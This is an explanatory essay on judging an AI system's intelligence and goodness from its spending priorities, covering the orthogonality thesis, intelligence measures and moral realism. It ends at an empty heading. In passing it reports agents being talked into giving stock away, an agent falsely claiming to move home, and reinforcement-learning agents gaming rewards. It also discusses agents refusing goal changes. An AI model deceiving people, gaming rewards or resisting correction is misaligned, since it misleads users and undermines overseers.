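# Judging an AI system's intelligence and goodness by its priorities

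## The question and the terms it needs

AI systems now make some decisions about money and other scarce resources on behalf of the people who run them. Observers tend to judge spenders by their priorities, and they judge AI systems the same way. If a system pays for something pleasant while a serious need goes unmet, some people think it is stupid and others think it is wicked. Whether the spending supports either judgment is partly a philosophical question about how intelligence, values and choice are related, and partly an empirical question about what can be learned from testing AI systems.

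Suppose an operator gives an AI system 100 units of money a month to spend as it sees fit, and the system spends 70 on bed nets that protect people from malaria and 30 on restoring old films. One observer calls the system unintelligent, because it should have easily seen that the last 30 units could have bought more nets. Another calls it bad, because it left people unprotected for the sake of films.

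The case is imaginary, but real practice is close to it. In *First AI agent donation made to a UK charity*, Lake (2026) reported a monthly Direct Debit to the food-bank charity Trussell, the first donation to a UK charity made entirely through an AI agent.

### What the spending record leaves out

The record consists of two payees and two amounts. To conclude from it that the system is unintelligent, the first observer has to assume either that the system was trying to do as much good as it could or that any intelligent system would try to. The observer also has to assume that more nets would have served that aim better. Otherwise, the 30 units could just as well be a competent purchase of something the observer does not value, rather than a mistake.

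People supply this premise without noticing. *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an imaginary AI whose only objective is to make tiny titanium cubes. Yudkowsky and Soares meant only to describe an unusual objective, but they report that many people hear the description as calling the AI stupid.

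The second observer must instead assume that the system knew, or should have known, what 30 more units of nets would do, that it was free to buy them, and that a good agent in its position would have bought them. These assumptions are hard to reconcile with the first observer's, because the first observer thinks the system pursued the right aim and failed, while the second thinks it succeeded at a wrong one. Both could be right about a system that never checked what nets achieve, but showing this would take evidence about how it searched and reasoned, which the accounts don't contain. A longer record would not help much, since twelve identical months would show that the pattern is regular but not what causes it.

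Something similar happened in late 2025, when Anthropic had its AI model Claude run a real vending kiosk in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, with a starting balance of $1,000. Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* listed a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish among the orders, called the purchases questionable and blamed them for the shop's financial ruin. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) added that journalists had talked the agent into giving its stock away, which a list of orders would not show. Being easily persuaded is still a weakness, but a different one from poor judgment about what to stock.

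### Five explanations of the 30 units

At least five explanations fit the spending, and they differ in what they imply.

1. The system values restored films. It treats them as worth having, and the 30 units bought what it was after. Nothing here counts against its intelligence. Whether it counts against its goodness depends on whether an agent may put money into films at all while malaria kills people, and that is a moral question which the accounts cannot settle.

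2. The system believes that more nets would do little good. Perhaps 70 units already cover every bed that the supplier can reach. If the belief is true, a further 30 units of nets would have been the stupid purchase, and the charge of neglecting people who needed nets falls away too. There is a catch, though. The 30 units could also have gone to vaccines or clean water, so a system that puts health first would need a similar belief about those. If it lacks one, its spending on films still wants explaining.

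3. The system estimates badly. It aims to do the most good and gets the sums wrong, say by counting every viewer of a restored film as a life transformed. Of the five, this gives the charge of low intelligence its best support, and even so the support is partial, because a bad estimate can come from poor information as well as from poor reasoning. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. One agent bought its employee the exact snowboard he already owned. That looks foolish, but the agents had only an interview of under ten minutes to go on and could not consult anyone once trading began. As for goodness, a bad estimate leaves the system's aims untouched, unless carelessness is itself a fault.

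4. The system had no better option. The net supplier may cap orders at 70 units a month, or the payment software may list only two payees. If the system also had no way to save the money or send it back, the 30 units say next to nothing about its intelligence or its goodness.

5. Someone instructed or trained the system to spend this way. A standing instruction may reserve 30 per cent for culture, whatever the operator later said about spending as it sees fit. The 30 units then show that the system can follow an instruction, and most of the moral question passes to whoever wrote it, with some left over if the system ought to have objected. Training is a harder case, because an AI system's values, if it has any, come largely from training. A system whose developers rewarded it for funding films may now value films, which leads back to the first explanation, or it may have picked up a narrow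 habit with no wider concern behind it.

Real examples of the last two are easy to find. In 2025 the AI Village, a project in which AI agents pursue goals in public, had four agents choose a charity and raise money for it. An AI Digest summary written by a language model reports that they raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for Malaria Consortium. The agents' JustGiving page, *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium*, says they started the second campaign because supporters in the EU could not donate to the first. Someone who saw only the totals might mistake the split for a view about the relative importance of the two causes.

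An employee in Project Deal told her agent to buy a gift for itself, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3. From the transaction record alone, this would look like a pointless use of her money. The instruction explains why the agent bought a gift but not why it chose ping-pong balls, which may reflect a preference or chance.

The explanations can also combine. An instruction might account for 10 of the 30 units and a taste for films for the other 20. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a language model's failure at a task shows it lacks an ability only if no equally good explanation leaves the ability in place. Likewise, the two observers can infer a bad value from a purchase they dislike only if no equally good explanation does without the bad value. The 70 units need the same scrutiny as the 30. Observers who approve of the nets rarely ask why the system bought them, but instruction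 or training could explain that purchase just as easily.

### Capability, propensity and values

A capability is something a system can do when it tries or is made to try. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The system in the case is capable of finding the most effective health charity if it usually does so when given that task. Its spending on films does not bear on this, because nobody knows whether it was trying to find such a charity.

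A propensity is what a system tends to do when several courses are open to it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from what a system can do. A system that puts about 30 units into culture month after month, when it could use them elsewhere, has a propensity to do so. A propensity can keep a system from achieving a result it is capable of. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about age or gender, which makes its assignments worse than they could be.

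Capability and propensity also follow different mathematical models in testing. In a standard model of capability, the probability of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the probability of success. For propensities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and l and u are the lowest and highest strengths that suit the task. Success is likely between these limits and less likely outside them, so a system can have too much or too little of a tendency.

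The width of the safe band depends on the stakes. In their example, a system likes red and must pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight liking for red is enough to make it choose wrongly, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong liking will. The same reasoning applies to the films. If 30 more units of nets would have done barely more good than the restorations, a faint preference for films explains the purchase. If they would have done a hundred times more good, the preference must be very strong, or one of the other four explanations applies.

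Values are narrower than propensities. A system's values are what it treats as worth bringing about, across many situations. The amounts in the case are round numbers, and a habit of dividing budgets into round numbers would be a propensity but not a value. A system that values old films should also show this in other situations, for example by advising a library against throwing them out. Romero and colleagues count values as one cluster among the 28 propensities they set out to measure. They take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose ten values include benevolence, security and hedonism. They distinguish the value of achievement, which can also serve as a standard for others, from the need to excel oneself. In the case, that is the difference between a system that would be content if another donor paid for the films and one that has to restore them itself. They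 add that it remains to be shown whether the distinction holds for artificial agents.

### Goals, preferences and urgency

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Nets are almost certainly an instrumental goal, since hardly anyone wants them except to prevent illness. Restoring films could be either kind. It is a final goal if the system values restored films for their own sake. It is an instrumental goal if the system restores them so that grateful film lovers will donate to the malaria fund, in which case the observer who called the system unintelligent may have missed that the restoration was part of a longer plan.

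A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what an agent chose among its options. The spending reveals a preference for the 70/30 split over the other splits the system could have made, but if the supplier had no more nets to sell, it reveals no preference for films over nets. A stated preference is one the agent reports when asked, as when the operator asks about the films and the system answers that culture matters too. In the ping-pong ball case, the purchase is the revealed preference, and the agent's message to the seller, that the balls were "exactly the kind of delightfully weird thing I'd want", is the stated one. The two agree, but this may be weak evidence of what the agent prefers, because an agent playing a part may both say and buy what suits the part. In another negotiation at the same market, an agent mentioned moving into a new home, which it had not done, and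 Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human online.

An urgent good meets a serious need, such as food, safety or treatment for disease. A non-urgent good, such as art, games or pure curiosity, is worth having but meets no serious need. Nets are urgent and restored films are not. "Urgent" here refers to how serious the need is, regardless of deadlines, so restored films are non-urgent even though they have the tighter deadline. Old film stock decays, and a reel may be past saving next year, while people will still need nets then.

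### Competence and performance

People often judge an AI system unintelligent by inferring that it cannot do something because it did not do it. This inference is invalid because of a distinction Noam Chomsky drew in linguistics in 1965 between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, the way that capacity shows on a particular occasion under particular constraints. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* gives the extreme example of a person who fails to read a page because something blocks their view, but who still knows how to read. Firestone applied the distinction to machines in 2020, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*.

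A system can perform well on a test without the competence it is meant to measure, or fail despite having it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) compares a student who passes a test by cheating with one who knows the material but fails from anxiety. It adds that researchers who study language models worry almost exclusively about the first kind of error, but the second also occurs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of whether a model can keep track of another person's false belief. A model that cannot reply in the required format may fail such a test even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has this ability.

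Changed circumstances can have the same effect. The AI Village repeated its fundraiser in 2026 with more capable agents, and they raised $510, against about $2,000 the year before. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to the audience. Fewer people followed along, humans could no longer join the agents' chat and help, and a fundraiser run by AI had lost some of its novelty. The agents did more impressive work than their predecessors, including several websites and a promotional video, though they aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. Tekofsky calls this a field experiment that cannot isolate causes, but it is still a reason to be cautious about ranking the two groups of agents by the money they raised.

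Suppose, then, that nets of the same quality were on sale at half the price and the system missed them. It may be unable to compare suppliers, or its search tool may have returned only the first few results. An operator could give it both price lists and ask which is cheaper. If it answers correctly every time, it can compare suppliers even though its shopping didn't show that. Good choices need to be interpreted with the same care. The agents in the first AI Village fundraiser chose Helen Keller International by relying on cost-effectiveness figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell, including an estimate of $3,500 per life saved. The choice was sensible, but it reflected much of GiveWell's competence as well as the agents' own.

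### The views in dispute

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much the 30 units reveal. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A rival view is that knowing what is worth doing is part of intelligence itself. A third view, from economics, is that choices that pass certain consistency tests reveal an agent's values. Critics of that view reply that choices alone cannot separate what an agent values from how well the agent pursues it. Moral philosophers disagree about whether spending on non-urgent goods shows an agent to be bad, and the answer depends partly on what "good" means. Experimenters disagree about whether language models' choices express stable values, and about how to tell a model that could not do something from one that would not.

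## The view that intelligence is independent of priorities

Many philosophers and AI researchers think of intelligence as skill at reaching goals, whatever the goals are. If they are right, a system could put all 100 units into old films, or into something much worse, and still be as intelligent as one that bought only nets.

### Reason and desire

The argument predates computers. In "Of the influencing motives of the will", a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. We use reason to discover facts, especially about what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market, and the total would not move him to act if he wanted neither. Reason cannot hold back a desire either, since only a contrary impulse could do that, and reason produces no impulses. This is what Hume meant by calling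 reason "the slave of the passions".

Hume also argued that desires, unlike beliefs, do not represent the world and so cannot be false. He compared being angry to being thirsty or over five feet tall. He therefore thought a desire could be called unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or if the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Even then, the mistake is in the judgment, not the desire. He accepted the extreme consequence that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger.

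Hume's account suggests a test. Someone who wants a fruit because they think it is delicious will stop wanting it once they learn that it isn't. Similarly, an operator could give the system good evidence of what 30 more units of nets would do. If the system then switched to nets, its spending on films probably rested on a false belief. If it accepted the evidence but kept funding films, and had no false beliefs about films either, Hume would not consider its choice unreasonable.

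He also explained that people resist this conclusion because some desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. An observer who thinks that intelligence alone would lead someone to choose the nets may be making this mistake, because wanting to protect people from malaria is also a desire, though a good and common one.

### Which minds are possible

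The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied a similar idea to artificial minds in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he stated the orthogonality thesis. He took "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. An agent can search for the best plan for any goal, including counting the grains of sand on Boracay or making as many paperclips as possible.

Bostrom's argument did not depend on Hume's view that beliefs cannot move an agent to act without a desire. Even if some beliefs can, a very intelligent agent might never form them, or might have desires strong enough to override them. He discussed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains unless they fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on any other day. Parfit called this irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, because the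 man could still be excellent at planning. Bostrom gave much the same answer to people who believe in objective moral facts.

His argument therefore depends on a narrow definition of intelligence, and a critic could choose a wider one. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, replies that redefining the word would not make a paperclip-making agent any less powerful. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses the word "wisdom" for what such an agent lacks. On its account, intelligence means pursuing a given goal well, while wisdom means asking whether the goal is worth the effort. The observer who called the film-buying system unintelligent could then call it unwise instead, but would have to give up the claim that it is bad at thinking.

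Bostrom himself stated limits to his thesis. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. He also noted that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible but very hard to build.

Stuart Armstrong, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, went further in both qualifying and defending the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He thought the word "intelligence" had too many connotations and preferred "efficiency", meaning how effectively an agent achieves its goals across varied situations. He conceded that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of being much less efficient. He excluded these, along with goals so complicated that an agent would need twenty years to check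 what its goal was. Neither exclusion covers restoring films, which is a simple goal unrelated to the agent's own intelligence.

For the goals that remain, Armstrong argued that anyone who denies the thesis must believe there is some goal no efficient agent could have. It would follow that a human society with vast resources and a million years to work could neither build an efficient agent with that goal, even under threat of destruction, nor pursue the goal efficiently itself. Armstrong thought this contradicted everything we know about human nature. A threat changes what people work towards without changing how intelligent they are, and people put great skill into tasks they care nothing about when someone pays or threatens them.

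He quoted an online commentator's question about how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. An opponent could answer that a chess program has no information about hunger. Armstrong's argument about oracles is harder to answer. An oracle here is a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. If someone connected it to a less capable system with an arbitrary goal, the second system could query the oracle for the action that would best achieve that goal and then take it. Together they would be a superintelligent agent with that goal and as much information about hunger as anyone has. Anyone who holds that great intelligence comes only with good goals would have to deny that such an oracle could be built.

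### Possible combinations and likely ones

These arguments show that a highly intelligent system can have strange goals, but not how often this would happen. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates the thesis as the claim that skill at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee any particular final goal. Such skill could still make some final goals more likely.

Suppose that 10 of 100 capable systems and 20 of 100 incapable ones spent money on films. A system picked at random from those 30 would be twice as likely to be incapable as capable. Spending money on films would then be evidence of low intelligence, even if the orthogonality thesis were true.

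Odd priorities are no evidence about a system's intelligence only if intelligence and priorities are uncorrelated among the systems that people actually build. Bostrom did not try to show this. Armstrong came closer with a weaker thesis, that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's final goals, but he said that his arguments did not prove even the thesis restricted to agents that people could build. He also pointed out that eminent scientists have ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, but a list of famous names is weak evidence. Still, the arguments show that an observer who judges intelligence by priorities needs evidence of a correlation and cannot rely on how strange the priorities seem.

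### Universal intelligence

If intelligence is skill at reaching goals, it should be possible to measure it without judging the goals. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made the best-known attempt. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and others, and condensed them into the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

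Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, and E contains every environment that a computer could in principle model and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

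The resulting ranking is often sensible. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because it does well in one complicated environment and fails in almost all others. A crude learner that remembers which actions were rewarded before will beat it. But nobody can calculate the scores exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledged that this makes a practical test hard to build. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them.

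In Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence, the source of the reward matters most for judging priorities. They wanted to be able to test any agent, including one that understands no language, so they could not explain the task to it. Instead, the environment sends the agent a reward, much as a trainer gives an animal food. The formula assumes that the agent wants this reward.

One of their own examples is a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins each round and the player guesses how many will land heads. A player who guesses correctly keeps both coins. With fair coins, a player who always guesses one head wins half the time and earns 50 cents a round on average, while a player who always guesses two heads earns 25 cents. The second player may not understand the odds, or it may understand them perfectly and like saying "two" more than it likes money. It earns the same either way,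 so its score cannot show whether it lacks understanding or has a different priority.

Later work on the measure makes the problem clearer. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) lets environments punish agents as well as reward them. An agent that collects large punishments across many environments has negative intelligence, and the paper argues that this makes perfect sense. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) considers measures that give a score of 0 to every agent whose actions would stay the same if rewards and punishments were swapped. It proves that under any such measure, an agent that scores 0.5 has a counterpart that treats punishments as the first agent treats rewards and scores −0.5. The two agents plan equally well and differ only in what they pursue.

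Legg and Hutter acknowledged this difficulty and wrote that a more accurate framework would include a separate goal system to interpret the state of the environment and reward the agent. They could not let the agent control the reward, because a perfect agent could then constantly give itself the maximum. Somebody else therefore has to decide what earns reward. If the operator in our case rewarded only nets, a system that split its money 70/30 would score lower than one that spent everything on nets. The lower score could reflect a lack of skill, but it could equally reflect a disagreement with the operator about films.

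### Optimisation power

A second measure is based on the agent's own preferences. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed ranking all N possible outcomes by how much the agent wants them and counting the number, n, that are at least as good as the one it achieved. The smaller the share n/N, the more impressive the result. The score in bits is log₂(N/n).

Suppose the system can fund or refuse each of ten projects, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible allocations. It chooses one that includes several film restorations. If we rank the allocations by what they do for film, with no ties, the chosen one comes first. Only 1 allocation in 1,024 is that good, so the system scores log₂(1,024) = 10 bits, the highest score possible. If we rank them by how much disease they prevent, the same allocation comes 512th. Half of all allocations are at least as good, so the system scores log₂(2)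 = 1 bit. A system choosing at random would do at least that well half the time.

The system made one choice, by one process, and that choice looks brilliant or mediocre depending on which values we assume the system has. The score also depends on what would have happened without the system. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review, includes this in its general set-up as a default probability distribution over outcomes. If the payment software would have picked the winning allocation half the time anyway, picking it scores 1 bit instead of 10.

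An observer could also inflate a system's score by choosing the values after seeing the allocation. Every allocation comes first under some ranking, so even a system that picked at random could receive 10 bits. Yudkowsky illustrated this problem with 30 coin flips that produce a random-looking string, since somebody could always claim that a mind had wanted that exact string. He answered that a guess about what an agent wants makes an explanation more complex, so it has to improve predictions enough to justify the added complexity.

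In our example, it takes 10 bits to specify which of the 1,024 allocations the system wanted. The guess explains only 10 bits, so a single month's spending gives no reason to believe it. A year of identical choices would not help, because "the system always makes that choice" is simpler and predicts them just as well. Yudkowsky made the same point about a coin that always comes up heads, which we can describe without saying that it wants heads.

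Talking about an agent's aims becomes useful when circumstances change and the agent still reaches the same result. Armstrong similarly counted an agent as having a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting points. The operator could close the account with the film laboratory, or double the laboratory's prices, and see whether the system finds another way to get films restored. If it does, this is evidence that it values films and is good at getting what it values. However, there is a proof that choices cannot separate values from ability without further assumptions.

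Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains. To be intelligent in this sense, the system would also have to do well at tasks other than allocating money, even if it scored highly for one allocation.

### Failing by one's own goals

On this view, an agent shows low intelligence when it pursues its own goals badly. Suppose a system wants as many film reels restored as possible and has 30 units to spend. One laboratory charges 10 units a reel and another, just as good, charges 6. If the system could easily have compared prices but pays the first laboratory to restore three reels, it has made a mistake, because the second could have restored five for the same money. Even someone who thinks films are a waste of money can agree that this is a mistake.

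The same applies when the goal is noble. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* discusses a dilemma from a psychology experiment published in 2000, in which a hospital administrator can spend $1,000,000 of the hospital's money on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy. Suppose his only aim is to save as many children as he can, and the same money would save four others. If he knows this and pays for the transplant anyway, he saves fewer children than he could have, however compassionate the decision looks.

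An agent can also lose through circular preferences. Suppose that a system prefers films to nets, vaccines to films, and nets to vaccines, and will pay 1 unit for each swap to something it prefers. It starts with nets and pays to swap them for films, then for vaccines, and then for nets again. It now has what it started with but is 3 units poorer. Philosophers say that a trader who collects this money has "money-pumped" the system. *there are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes such an agent as losing something that the agent itself values. The post disputes the further claim that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid such losses.

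A bad result is not enough to show a failure of this sort. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player gets the note only by saying yes. After twelve rounds, an intelligent player will have learned to say yes, but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Saying yes was still the more intelligent choice, given what the player could know.

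The observer also has to know the agent's goals. A system that pays the more expensive laboratory may want to keep it in business, and one that pays for a series of trades that leaves it where it started may enjoy trading. A system that values both nets and films would be making a mistake with the 70/30 split if it could have foreseen that spending the 100 units another way would produce more of both.

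### Goals that make their holder less intelligent

One objection to this view is that some goals would make an agent worse at thinking. Bostrom and Armstrong accept this for an agent that wants to be stupid, but the objection may also apply to dull goals. An agent that cared only about films might have no curiosity about anything else, learn little, and fall behind agents with wider interests.

Arbital answers that an agent can be curious for instrumental reasons. An intelligent paperclip maker will study electromagnetism if that would help it make more paperclips. A system devoted to old films would similarly have reason to learn about the chemistry of decaying film stock, copyright law and fundraising. If the critic can see that curiosity would be useful, a sufficiently intelligent agent can see it too. Arbital also uses a hypothetical in which aliens offer us a million dollars for every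 paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical questions.

This reply works best for an agent that is already intelligent. A beginner cannot know which subjects will turn out to be useful, so curiosity for its own sake might help it become intelligent. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the related argument that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always has values built into it. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic for assuming that intelligence and values are completely separate. This is a good reason to expect an agent's goals to influence what it becomes good at, but it does not rule out an agent using broad abilities for an odd purpose, since some humans devote great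 ability to very strange projects even though they evolved too.

Another version of the objection is that an intelligent agent would reflect on a pointless goal and give it up. Arbital replies with a story about Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would judge the pill by his current values. A paperclip maker would judge a change of goals by how many paperclips would result, and would usually refuse it. The comparison assumes that the agent knows what it values. Bostrom observed that humans often seem content to let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know exactly what those values are, and an AI system with similarly unclear values might also change its goals.

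The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted the thesis for a different reason. Commenting on the Arbital entry, he called 99% confidence far too high, even for a weaker version of the thesis that required an agent with an unusual goal to be only half as efficient as other agents. He would still have called that version very likely. But he thought that if some goals were a handicap, human values were more likely to be among them than making paperclips, because systems that simply wanted to reproduce and expand their influence might have an advantage.

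## The view that intelligence includes knowing what is worth doing

The opposing view is that knowing what to aim at is part of thinking well. Someone who holds this view can accept that the system in our case compares prices, picks the best laboratory and gets as many reels restored as anyone could for the money. They would still say the system lacks part of intelligence if it cannot see that preventing malaria matters more.

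### Cleverness and practical wisdom

This view relies on the distinction Aristotle drew between cleverness and practical wisdom in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Cleverness, he wrote, is the ability to achieve whatever goal we have set ourselves. We praise it when the goal is noble and call it mere smartness when the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a true grasp of which goals are worth pursuing.

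A clever but bad person can work out correctly how to get what he wants, get it, and end up with a great evil. Aristotle thought that such a person deliberates well relative to a particular end, but not well without qualification. Doing the right thing is not enough for good deliberation either, since someone can arrive at it from a false premise. A system that spent all 100 units on bed nets because it mistook them for fishing nets would have made the right purchase through bad reasoning.

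Aristotle also explained why a bad person gets the ends wrong. Reasoning about action starts from a premise about what is best, and he thought only a good person can see this premise, because wickedness deceives us about it. So nobody can be practically wise without being good. He also thought that being fully good requires practical wisdom, and he compared a person who is naturally brave or just but lacks wisdom to a strong body that moves without sight and stumbles badly.

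If Aristotle was right, our two observers are describing the same fault. A system that funds films because it misjudges what matters is unwise, and it is unwise because it is not good. The observer who called it unintelligent can therefore say that it fails to see something true, which is not possible on Hume's account. But making the system cleverer would only improve its choice of means. To argue that a more intelligent system would have better priorities, the observer needs a reason to think that intelligence itself enables a system to see what matters.

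### The argument from moral realism

Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, seems to supply that reason. The argument has three steps:

1. There are truths about what matters, and they do not depend on anyone's opinions or desires.
2. A better reasoner discovers more of these truths.
3. A reasoner that discovers them comes to pursue what matters.

On this view, a sufficiently good reasoner would pursue what matters, so a system with foolish priorities must have reasoned badly somewhere. *Against Coercion* (2026) applies this argument to AI. It holds that if moral realism is true and an AI system is a genuine moral agent, the system will adopt objective values whether or not its designers want it to.

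The argument does not establish which priorities are foolish. Whether it is wrong to restore films while people need nets is a separate moral question, and a system that reasons better than the observer might answer it better. If the argument is sound, an observer who knows the system is the better reasoner should treat its spending on films as some evidence that they matter more than the observer thought.

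In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether any are true) accepted or leaned towards moral realism.

The usual argument that intelligence would uncover moral truths compares them with mathematical ones. Nobody can see or touch a number, yet good reasoners discover facts about numbers. An AI system capable of taking over the world would have to know calculus, and it would be odd if the same general ability failed only in ethics. Human history offers some support. Natural selection shaped people to survive and reproduce, but they have used their evolved ability to reason to question some of their evolved instincts. Supporters also point to Parfit's imaginary man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. They think anyone who reasoned well enough would see that the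 day of the week makes no difference to how bad the pain is.

The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks. Careful reasoning can expose the error of believing in a married bachelor because the belief is contradictory, but someone who thinks that restoring films matters more than preventing malaria may hold a repugnant view without contradicting himself. If reasoning consists mostly of weighing evidence and removing inconsistencies, two excellent reasoners who start from different convictions could each reach a consistent view and still disagree. Parfit's man has no false beliefs about pain, time or himself. The example is meant to show that a preference can be irrational even if it fits everything else the person believes and wants, but that wouldn't establish that clever people would lose it.

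Supporters can reply that reasoning also includes recognising new truths, as when someone first realises that a preference is arbitrary. That may be true, but the reply comes close to assuming what the argument was supposed to prove. If "reasoning well" includes recognising what matters, then good reasoners recognise what matters by definition, and we can no longer infer from a system's skill at mathematics or planning that it reasons well.

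### Knowing what is good and not caring

Even a reasoner that knew every moral truth might not act on it. *Against Coercion* itself points out that people can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, though they are obliged not to. Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom, which involves commanding what to do, from understanding, which involves only judging. A system with perfect understanding could explain exactly why nets are better than films and still pay the film laboratory.

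Dung thinks this gap defeats the argument. The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, so it allows an intelligent system to be the best moral reasoner in the world. Such a system could write outstanding papers on ethics even if its only final goal was to make paperclips, and nothing in the papers would motivate it to change that goal.

People sometimes change their final goals after reflection, and Dung offers two explanations. Human final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which reflection does not change. Or humans and AI systems may differ in this respect. The first explanation is doubtful, since hunger strikers put a cause ahead of food. The second is more plausible, but the difference has to be shown for each kind of AI system.

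Internalist philosophers hold that moral judgement brings motivation with it. In the strong form that Dung considers, anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Weaker forms limit this claim to people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or allow other motives to outweigh the moral one. A superintelligent system might not meet those conditions, so the argument depends on the strong form.

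In the 2020 survey, about 41% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45% favoured the opposite view, externalism. If opinions on realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27% would hold both views. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower.

Strong internalism may not help even if it is true. Dung considers an amoralist, such as a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice and feels no inclination to follow it. A strong internalist accepts that this professor could exist but denies that the professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong. Perhaps the professor uses "wrong" only to mean what other people call wrong, or has not fully grasped the concept. The same could be said of an AI system that said killing was wrong and then killed everyone. Internalism gives us a reason to say that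 the system made no genuine moral judgement, but not to expect it to behave well.

This is a good answer to anyone who hopes that intelligence will make AI safe, but a weaker one to an observer who claims only that the system lacks part of intelligence. If a system that does not care about killing has failed to grasp the concept of wrongness, there is something it does not understand. Dung replies that the system lacks only the link between judgement and motivation, and that this link is independent of intelligence. It is hard to see how evidence could settle this, because the system might answer every question about ethics correctly, and its behaviour could then be described either as not really understanding or as not caring.

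The philosopher Peter Railton suggests, more modestly, that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other, and he points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, a system that became highly intelligent would probably also acquire moral sensitivity, and removing it could seriously impair the system's other abilities. Dung again replies that moral ability is not the same as moral motivation. But the two may not be fully separable, because responding appropriately to someone's suffering plausibly includes being moved by it. On Railton's view, foolish priorities would be evidence of low intelligence, and Bostrom's thesis is compatible with this.

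Dung's evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding some outcomes. Systems that play video games often find an exploit that earns points without playing the game as intended, and some move in circles indefinitely to collect points. These systems are very good at pursuing a pointless goal. Dung leaves open whether such an arbitrary reward could also train the range of abilities a system would need for complex real-world tasks.

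### Instrumental and general intelligence

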